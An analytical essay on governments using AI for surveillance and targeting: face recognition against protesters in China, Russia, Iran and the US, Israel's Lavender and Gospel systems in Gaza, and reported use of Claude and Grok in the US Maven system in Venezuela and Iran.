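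The headline reduction of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error in the basic calculation that runs from almost nothing to about a half. In three-month periods with average weather, more police AI made practically no difference to unrest. The results therefore suggest that face recognition weakened flare-ups but did not lower the everyday level of discontent.

Well-run local governments might both buy new technology and have fewer protests, which would make the software look more effective than it is. To test this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, and found that it had no significant effect on unrest. The main result also held after they accounted for how many police officers each area had hired. But a police force that bought AI may also have taken steps that don't appear in contracts, such as recruiting informers, and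 none of the study's checks could detect that.

A contract also shows only that the police bought software, not that they used it. The study doesn't establish whether unrest fell because officers arrested organisers or because people were afraid of the cameras. China's censors may have kept some events out of the news, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. The contract data end in 2019, before police had language models like DeepSeek. The economists do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

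Two of their other findings matter for the worry about rulers who need fewer people. A year after buying face recognition, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The contracts also strengthened the suppliers, so a government that buys surveillance software can help pay for the next version. In the two years after its first security contract from an area with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for ordinary businesses. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

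Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, doubt that all this has given China's rulers firm control. They cite the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests and found that public dissent continued to rise as surveillance expanded. This is compatible with the economists' results, because face recognition could prevent some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause even more. The monitor can't count the protests that surveillance prevented, and it may also have become better at finding the ones that took place. The protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022, however, were obvious without careful counting. They grew over several months despite the cameras and censors, and ended with crowds openly criticising the central leadership.

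## Face recognition against protesters, women and migrants in Russia, Iran and the United States

Police in Moscow have used face recognition to find a peaceful protester, Iran uses it to enforce its headscarf law, and American immigration agents use it to identify people in the street. The software works much the same way in all three countries, but people's chances of challenging it differ greatly. The Moscow protester won his case in an international court, but Russia had stopped responding to the court. Iranian women have the support of a United Nations inquiry but little other recourse. Americans can sue, and several have, but judges have so far restricted arrests more than scanning.

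### Why a match is only a probability

Face recognition software at an airport gate may only need to compare a traveller with her passport photograph. An officer in the street who doesn't know a person's name has to search a whole database, which makes a false match more likely.

A high score means only that the software rated two pictures as similar. How much an officer should trust a match also depends on how likely the person being identified was to be in the database.

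Suppose agents scan 1,000 people against 200 million photographs and see only the best match for each. Two strangers match once in a billion comparisons, and the software finds 95% of the people who are in the database. Anybody it misses, or who is not in the database, still has about an 18% chance of matching a stranger. If 900 of the 1,000 are in the database, the agents get about 855 right names and 26 wrong ones, so 97% of the matches are right. If only 100 are in it, they get about 95 right names and 164 wrong ones, so most matches are wrong.

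The database that American immigration agents search draws on passport photographs, visa records and criminal justice records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Someone who crossed the border unnoticed and never applied for anything may not be in it, so a match is probably least reliable for some of the people the agents most want to identify.

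Live camera systems compare every passer-by with a watchlist. Even a short list can produce many false alarms when the crowd is large. If a million passengers pass the cameras in a day and the list has 1,000 faces, the system makes a billion comparisons. An error rate of one in a million would produce about a thousand false alarms.

### Russia: the man with the cardboard figure

In September 2017, about 3,000 of Moscow's cameras had live face recognition. Three years later, all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had it, and by 2022 Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras. These figures come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which also describes in detail how police found Nikolay Glukhin, who took a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the underground in August 2019.

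The day after Glukhin's protest, the anti-extremism unit of the underground police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not identify him, but the police had his name and address in less than two days. They also collected recordings from station cameras. On 30 August they went to his home while he was out, and arrested him at an underground station about an hour later. Glukhin said the police told him that the cameras had recognised him.

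His offence was minor. Russians may protest alone without notifying the authorities unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure counted as such an object because it had a prop, and fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283.

The Russian government argued that everything the police did was lawful. The European judges accepted that Russian law, including a decree on cameras in the underground, gave the police some basis for their actions. But they had "strong doubts" about the quality of that law, which set no limits on whom the police could search for with face recognition, or for what offence. They ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. They did not ban face recognition, and Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the judgment as allowing police to use it if detailed rules and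 safeguards are in place.

The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. Russia had left the European human rights convention by then, and its government had not communicated with the court about the case since March 2022. The judges held that the convention still applied to events before Russia left, but the court has no police to enforce its judgments.

There were other cases like Glukhin's. The judgment quotes OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, as saying that after the protests of January 2021 police detained suspected participants at work and in university classes, and took one person out of a school lesson. Police usually recorded only that an officer had "identified" the person. OVD-Info had to infer the use of face recognition from the circumstances, so nobody outside the police can say how many arrests it led to.

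Police have up to a year to bring such a case. OVD-Info warned that they could time court hearings so that several protests counted as a "repeated" violation, which is a crime. The activist shown on Glukhin's cardboard figure faced up to five years in prison on that charge.

Press reports from 2022 describe police stopping known activists in the Moscow metro before they reached a protest. This is technically plausible, because police can use the same cameras to find people on their way to a protest as they can to find them a week after one.

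Arresting people after a protest, or stopping them on their way to one, spares the police a confrontation with a crowd. Officers facing thousands of people may hesitate or refuse to act, but a few officers can arrest one person on a station platform. A ruler with face recognition cameras still needs police, but fewer of them have to face a crowd they might refuse to act against.

### Iran: cameras, drones and volunteers

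Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In March 2025 a UN fact-finding mission reported on how the government uses technology to enforce the law. The mission was an official inquiry, but it could not compel Iranian officials to answer questions.

UN investigators obtained a copy of Nazer, the app that Iranian police offer for reporting uncovered women. They also reported that the authorities had installed face recognition at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran. They believed, with less certainty, that cameras on major roads were also used to search for uncovered women, according to The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns*. The drones and the new face recognition software date from April 2024, according to Greyman-Kennard's *Iran using drones, advanced tech in crackdown on women's rights*.

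A drone operator can see by eye that a woman's head is uncovered, but finding out who she is requires a photograph to compare her with. A university gate is a convenient place to identify women, since the university probably has a photograph of every student.

Nazer needs little or no AI. Police and approved members of the public use it to report women in vehicles, and in September 2024 the authorities extended it to ambulances, taxis and public transport, according to *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent*. The authorities have also continued to confiscate women's vehicles over alleged violations. A report may be based on one stranger's glimpse of a passing car, so mistakes and false accusations seem likely.

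The investigators called this "state-sponsored vigilantism" and said the government presents it as a civic responsibility. Iran's mission to the UN did not immediately respond to the findings. The Nazer app depends on thousands of reports from people willing to inform on their neighbours and would be useless if most Iranians ignored it, so it is a poor example of a government replacing people with machines.

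More accurate face recognition can protect innocent people from being mistaken for someone else, but it would not help Iranian women whom cameras correctly identify as breaking the headscarf law. These women also have few ways to fight back. The mission's members said that the authorities had shut down Instagram accounts and confiscated SIM cards, particularly those of human rights defenders, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Iran Fact Finding Mission*. The findings describe enforcement before the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, which may have changed the government's priorities and equipment.

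### The United States: Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and the border agency, CBP, both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began using in May 2025. An agent photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and the app sends the pictures to CBP, where matching software from the company NEC returns "possible matches" with biographical details. This description comes from the department's own list of its AI systems, the *AI Use Case Inventory*. The department says the app helps officers in the field who have limited information about the people they meet. That need is real, since some people carry no documents and others lie, and a quick search could also clear a citizen.

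The public first learned of the app from leaked emails, which the technology news site 404 Media reported in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. According to user manuals that the site later saw and described in *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the app used 200 million images and let agents see a person's nationality and whether an immigration judge had ordered deportation. The inventory confirmed the app's existence in January 2026. A week later, Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported, from federal records, that the government databases behind the app held more than 1.2 billion face images.

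Illinois and Chicago are suing DHS and allege that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times. They cite department documents that let agents scan anyone they encounter, even without a specific reason to suspect the person is in the country illegally, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*.

During a raid in Oregon in 2025, agents scanned a detained woman twice with ICE's facial recognition app and got two different names, both wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. If the agents had stopped after the first scan, the app might not have shown them that the name was wrong.

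According to 404 Media, ICE has told lawmakers that a result from the app is a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. This contradicts the department's description of the results as possible matches. Even a correct match only leads to a record, which may be out of date. An earlier DHS policy barred enforcement based solely on face recognition, as civil liberties groups pointed out in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025).

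### People who watched the agents

In January 2026 immigration agents carried out a large operation in Maine, and some residents filmed them. Colleen Fagan was filming from a car park when one agent held a phone up to her face and another appeared to record her number plate. When she asked why, the second agent said they had "a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. Elinor Hilton, filming elsewhere, heard agents say she was going on a watchlist.

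Fagan and Hilton sued. The US District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) recounts these events, but the judge assumed the women's account was true for this early ruling and did not investigate it. DHS did not dispute that the agents had acted against its policy. It called the remarks "empty threats" and said it had reminded agents not to make them. Two officials swore that ICE and its investigations branch had searched their databases and found that nobody had entered the women's information.

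The denial may be true but incomplete, because the officials described searches of ICE's databases, not CBP's. According to the order, DHS keeps photographs taken with Mobile Fortify for 15 years, along with the place of the encounter, in the Automated Targeting System. CBP uses this system to screen travellers. It is also unclear whether the agents were using Mobile Fortify or only filming.

Other evidence casts doubt on the department's claim that it had no such policy. In a memo obtained by CNN, agents were told to "capture all images, license plates, identifications, and general information" on protesters and others. Two ICE officials also told Reuters that the agency had an internal system for information on protesters, according to Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS’ use of facial recognition against protesters*. Both press reports rely on leaks or unnamed sources, while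 the denials are sworn but come from the accused agency.

In July 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, and three other observers sued DHS in California. One of them, Nicole Cleland, says that a Border Patrol agent stopped his car, walked up to her and told her he had "facial recognition". EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the department retaliated against observers, including by cancelling their membership of schemes that speed trusted travellers through airports. CBP continuously checks members against the Automated Targeting System, so someone can lose her membership because of a new record even if she has no trip planned.

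These are allegations, and face recognition may not explain all of them. Agents also photographed the other two women's number plates, and a plate can be traced to the car's owner without AI.

The legal argument depends on the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech. The main exception is for records "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". DHS could argue that protecting its agents falls under this exception, but the plaintiffs say Congress did not mean it to cover people who merely watch the agents.

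Until February 2025, when it removed the document from its website within a month of Trump taking office, DHS also had a directive against using face recognition to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. DHS told the court in Maine that a general policy still protects such people, so it may have dropped only the rules specific to face recognition. There is no public evidence that Trump ordered agents to scan observers, although the deportation campaign is his policy.

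### ImmigrationOS and students' social media

In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay the American data company Palantir $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS, according to a timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The system is meant to help ICE choose whom to arrest, track who has left the country and manage deportation cases. As with the police platform in Xinjiang, much of its power comes from joining databases, which doesn't have to involve AI.

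Another app, Elite, shows agents a map of possible targets, according to court records. ICE agents in Oregon testified that they had used it in late 2025, and the records suggest that Elite and a face recognition tool helped lead to street arrests, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) uses records from the Maine case to show that ICE's data on a person can reach CBP's border screening. If so, a search of ICE's own databases would not establish what data CBP can see.

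In March 2025 unnamed State Department officials told reporters that the department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support of Hamas, and would cancel visas on that basis. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) reported that ICE also has AI tools for reviewing social media. Errors are harder to prove here than in face recognition, where the software either names the right person or doesn't. Officials can disagree about whether a sarcastic post or a photograph of a demonstration expresses support for terrorism. Students also can't easily explain a post if they don't know which one the software picked out.

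### What Americans could do about it

Reason notes that no comprehensive law governs the federal government's use of face recognition. Senate Democrats have introduced a bill to bar ICE and CBP from using it, according to Biometric Update's *Mobile Fortify*. For now, the main written limits come from the executive branch itself.

The White House budget office gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to add basic safeguards to their "high-impact" AI systems or stop using them. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS classified Mobile Fortify as high-impact. In January, eight months after agents began using the app, the department listed all eight safeguards as still in progress, including testing, operator training and a way to appeal.

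DHS published its next update in July, months after the deadline. By then it had filled in most of the missing information on its high-impact systems, but an analyst quoted in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) asked what had happened between April and July. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions. The inventory is useful to journalists and courts, but the deadline was weak protection because the budget office and DHS answer to the same president. The public inventory is also incomplete, with more than 60 of the department's AI uses appearing only on an internal version, according to a report summarised in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*.

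Judges are independent of the president, but they need a specific harm to remedy. In March 2026 the court in Maine refused Fagan and Hilton an emergency order. The judge found that the evidence so far did not justify one and that their request was too broad and vague to enforce. But he said the case raised "serious constitutional issues". The lawsuit could continue.

A court in Oregon went further in February 2026 and restricted how agents there make arrests. It found a pattern of warrantless arrests in which agents had not considered, as the law requires, whether each person was likely to flee, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The ruling limits what agents may do after software leads them to someone, but it does not cover the software itself.

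Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let him sue the detective and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether the detective relied on the match alone, and the ruling may not apply to immigration arrests, which follow different rules.

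Osorio at least knew that police had arrested him, and he could prove where he had been. If an immigration agent scans someone and lets them go, that person may never find out that DHS will keep the photograph for 15 years.

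## Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza

The Israeli army used software to help choose which buildings and people to bomb in Gaza. The war began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240 on 7 October 2023.

The most detailed account of the software is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, a left-leaning Israeli news site, and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting described the software to Abraham. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of the report.

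### Three tools

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings that the army says militants operate from. The army has described the system in its own publications. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that the system generates targets "almost automatically".

Lavender rates almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group, and marks suspected militants. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the people Lavender marks and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home. The officers said the army preferred to strike suspected militants at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there.

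The army wanted such tools because it had changed its rules. In earlier wars it bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to confirm each man's rank, find his address and check that he was in. After 7 October, the officers said, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target for bombing at home, whatever his rank. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, had already called human staff a "bottleneck" in a book he published under a pen name in 2021.

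### One target, from data to strike

Lavender's developers gave it data on known militants, and it learned which features they share. The commander's book says useful features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. A Gaza resident with several such features gets a higher rating.

The first human decision is made by officers, who set the rating threshold that makes someone a target, and it applies to everyone in Gaza at once. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. B. also said that when they defined militants more broadly, the software began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

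If a person's rating is high enough, an officer checks that the person is male, for instance by listening to their voice on an intercepted call. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice would suggest a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day.

Next, somebody had to enter the man into the tracking software, which fairly junior officers could do. One said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

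When the software indicated that a targeted man was home, an officer compared the number of civilians likely to die with the permitted maximum. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Other software estimated how many people were in the house, often wrongly. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants to save the expensive ones, and these usually destroyed the whole house. Nobody checked again before the strike that the man was still home, so sometimes he had already left.

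People therefore made decisions throughout, but commanders had set the most important rules in advance, including which ranks to bomb at home and how many civilians could die. The only check on this man's identity took 20 seconds and confirmed that he was male.

### What a 10% error rate means

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly, and the army then approved its use without further checking the evidence. At its peak, B. said, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If 10% of them were errors, 3,700 of them did not belong to the armed groups. How many of those 3,700 the army killed is unknown, because nobody has published how many people on the list it attacked.

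The 10% error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 13%, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 misidentified people.

Changing the threshold could matter much more. People with lower ratings resemble known militants less, so a lower threshold would normally raise the error rate. In an invented example, if the sample came from a list of 27,000 people, 10% of them wrongly listed, and a lower threshold then added 10,000 more, half of them wrongly, the longer list would contain 7,700 errors, or 21%.

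A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

Lavender was very accurate by another measure. If it wrongly marked 3,700 of the nearly 2.3 million people who were not militants, its error rate among them was under 0.2%. As with face recognition, even a tiny error rate produces thousands of mistakes when software searches a whole population.

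Mistaken identity may explain only a small part of the civilian deaths. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the army bombs 100 such houses and Lavender is wrong about ten of the men, the strikes kill 1,010 civilians. A review that removed those ten men would save 110 of them, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 900. In this example, the decision to bomb family homes does far more harm than the software's errors.

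UN figures cited by Abraham are consistent with this. In the first month of the war, 6,120 people, more than half of the dead, belonged to 1,340 families. The figures do not show how many of them died in strikes on targets that Lavender had identified.

### Approval without review

B.'s account shows how automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, can develop. He said officers at first checked the software's output for mistakes, but came to rely on it because it was usually right.

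According to B., the most common mistake happened when a militant gave his phone to his son, his brother or another man. The 20-second check also could not reveal this, because an officer listening for a male voice would hear one and approve the strike. He would rarely catch Lavender's mistakes, so he would have little reason to trust it less.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Sources said the army asked them to treat Lavender's results essentially as orders. An officer could follow that instruction while doubting the software. Training could make him more sceptical, but it would not give him permission to spend an hour on each case.

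One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If each review took an hour, 100 analysts would need a little over nine weeks. A large army could have done the longer reviews, but it would have had to bomb more slowly. One officer defended the short reviews, saying that in war there is no time to investigate every target and that junior militants did not justify the effort.

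B. also defended the software by saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Everyone there, himself included, had lost people on 7 October, he said. "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The army still needed an officer's approval, but the software made it easier for him to give it, which is relevant to the worry about rulers needing less cooperation.

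### The army's denial

The IDF told +972 that it does not use AI to decide who is a militant. It called the systems "auxiliary tools" and said that an analyst must independently verify each target and that officers weigh the military advantage of each attack against the expected harm to civilians. In April 2024, it told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. UPI (2024) reported that Nadav Shoshani, an army spokesman, defended Lavender by name a few days later.

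The IDF also blames Hamas for fighting from homes, hospitals and schools. The six officers partly agreed, but said many of these strikes hit men in houses where no military activity was taking place.

The "database" description is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of the AI centre in the army's Unit 8200 gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war. He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the army had used it in Gaza in May 2021, and that officers ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. He may have been describing a different system, but the army evidently had software that did much more than store records.

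The two accounts of the human checks could both be true, since the army's written procedures may require an independent review even if some units were told to skip it. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said it had acted lawfully.

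The officers' accounts also partly conflict. One source, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. But others said the army approved Lavender for automatic use about two weeks into the war and expanded the tracking list after that. They may have served in different units or misremembered the dates. If E.'s account holds for the whole army, Lavender led to fewer strikes than the 37,000 figure suggests.

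Neither the officers nor the army has published records that would let outsiders trace one person from a rating to a strike. The officers have not produced the list or the results of the sample, and the army has not released its error rates or shown how long its analysts spent on each name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the army used AI more for speed than accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems.

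Human Rights Watch (2024) studied four of the army's digital tools and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. In a related release, *Gaza: Israeli Military’s Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm*, it says that acting on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny would violate the laws of war if civilians were harmed. Whether this applies depends on whose account of the reviews is true, the officers' or the army's. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further and argue that Lavender itself breaks international humanitarian law.

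### New testimony in 2026

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary, *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that the killing of civilians was intentional, not a by-product of the war. They say they had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the 24 soldiers may include some of the six officers from 2024.

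On 11 September, the IDF rejected the allegations and said nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the army. In a longer rebuttal on 1 October, it denied that it had let AI select targets or had approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026). This time it described the witnesses as junior intelligence personnel, i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reported. That is a better objection, since a junior officer may know exactly how he approved a strike but little about the army's overall strategy.

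A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. The finding concerns the conduct of the war as a whole and does not establish whether Lavender had a 10% error rate or how long officers spent on their checks.

### Intercepted calls and Microsoft's cloud

Surveillance supplies the data for all these tools. In March 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was building a language model similar to ChatGPT and training it on about 100 billion words of intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. Officers would be able to question the model about people under surveillance, but the reporters could not find out whether the army had begun to use it. Language models sometimes invent facts, and a Palestinian would have no way to correct an invented answer about himself.

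In August 2025 the same outlets reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza. *From Silicon Valley to Gaza* (Adarsh, 2025) summarizes The Guardian's reporting.

In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It opened a new review after the August report, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used Microsoft's AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off one unit in the ministry from certain cloud storage and AI services, but kept providing Israel with cybersecurity services.

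The review relied on Microsoft's business records, and the company did not look at the stored files. The review is therefore good evidence that the ministry used the services, but not that a particular recording led to a strike. The cut-off had limited effect because a customer can move its data. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story.

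In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on its contracts with security agencies worldwide and new ways for employees to report concerns, according to Ynet's Hebrew article *After the storm over the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026). The changes followed an outside investigation, according to another Hebrew report (Fialkov, 2026). The company still faces complaints, including a request by campaigners on 7 December that the Dutch data regulator investigate its hosting of an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work or medical care, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*.

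### What political leaders ordered

The best-known evidence about Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is an exchange with the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, about 48 hours into the war. Halevi told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu replied, and told him to bring down buildings. The newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth reported the exchange, and Ben Daniel (2026) retells it in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinionated analysis for +972.

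If the account is accurate, the army's approval process was holding back a prime minister who wanted more bombing. Ben Daniel argues that AI removed this obstacle. He notes that by 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

The army hit about 750 targets a day in the first two days of the war, before it approved Lavender for automatic use, and about 410 a day over the next 33, so AI did not raise the pace above its starting level. It may have helped the army keep striking after it had used up the targets it had prepared before the war. Looser rules on civilian deaths would have had a similar effect, and nobody outside the army can tell how much each contributed.

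There is no public evidence that Netanyahu chose Lavender's threshold or knew that officers were spending 20 seconds on each person. B. said his superiors shouted at officers for more targets, but he did not say the pressure came from politicians. The officer who added 1,200 people to the tracking list said such decisions "were not made at high levels".

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The charges, which both men reject, include using starvation as a method of war and being responsible, as civilian superiors, for attacks on civilians. The court's published summary does not mention AI, and a commander can be responsible for unlawful attacks whether his officers found the targets with software or by hand.

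## Claude and Maven in US operations in Venezuela and Iran

The US military uses targeting software called the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which also supplies ICE. Senior American officials have said they relied on it to choose targets in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to press reports, the system contained Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Claude had already played some part in the capture of Venezuela's president that January. On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, and people still disagree about whether AI was involved.

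### From raw data to an approved strike

Maven is a decision-support system that combines satellite and drone images, intercepted signals and written intelligence reports on one shared map. Image-recognition software marks objects that look military, such as a missile launcher, and an intercepted radio signal from the same spot can support the identification. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported from official statements that Maven also helps officers decide which targets come first and which weapons to use on them. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Maven had already provided targeting information for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024.

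A language model can help with written reports, which image recognition can't, and analysts write far more of these than any officer can read. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* says that Claude, inside Maven, turns intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. This is useful, but a summary can omit a crucial detail, and a model can only summarise reports it has access to.

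Other accounts give Claude a bigger role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying earlier press reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The attackers hit about that many targets that day. If these were the same targets, commanders rejected almost none of the suggestions, but it seems more likely that journalists used one number for both. It is also unclear whether "suggested" means that Claude found new targets or only put an existing list in order.

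Claude was one of at least two language models involved. In June 2026 the US government told a court that the military was using Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. This statement is on the official record, so it is stronger evidence than the leaks about Claude. But *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) explains that the government made it while defending Musk's data centre in a lawsuit. The government therefore had a reason to make Grok sound important. Because more than one model was involved, a report that "the AI in Maven" did something doesn't establish which company's model did it.

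Under American doctrine, a military commander makes the final decision on whether to strike a target and must distinguish military sites from civilian ones. Before that, officers can ask analysts to check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, a step called "target vetting". The Decoder notes that vetting is optional, so a commander can lawfully approve a target that nobody has rechecked.

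### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a raid on Caracas and took him to the United States to face drug charges. On 13 February The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters said it could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Most other coverage, including *US Military Used Anthropic's AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says* (Christou, 2026), repeats the same leak, so it adds no independent support.

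Nobody has said publicly what Claude did. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) mentions "AI-enabled targeting" that helped the military bomb several sites in Caracas. Other summaries of the leak leave this out, and the targeting AI may not have been Claude. Claude might have been used to plan part of the raid or only to summarise Spanish documents.

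An Anthropic spokesperson told Fox News that the company could not comment on any specific operation and that every use of Claude must comply with its usage policies (*AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*). Those policies forbid using Claude to facilitate violence, which is hard to reconcile with a raid that included bombing, unless Claude's role was remote from the fighting or the military had different terms.

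After the raid, an Anthropic employee reportedly asked someone at Palantir how the military had used Claude (Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture*). If so, the employee could not find out from Anthropic's own records. OpenAI can read what people type into ChatGPT, but a company may not be able to see how its model is used when a contractor runs it for the military.

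### A target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together. Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

This is the average gap between targets, not the time somebody had to check each one. The time for review depends on how many people were checking and when they started. At the same pace, 100 teams working in parallel would have had nearly two and a half hours for each target. Checking could also have begun long before the first missile, because the administration reportedly spent weeks planning the war. If it spent three weeks, 20 teams working round the clock could have given ten hours to each of the 1,000 targets.

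If a proper check took an hour per target, checking all 1,000 targets would have taken 25 people one working week. The Pentagon can afford 25 people, though it may not have had enough with the right training. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find anybody to fill targeting jobs.

Pace matters more once the fighting has begun. By the end of the first month, 13,000 targets had been struck, or about 410 a day after the opening day. Officers can list fixed buildings in advance, but if they spot a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, they have to check it within that time, however many analysts they employ.

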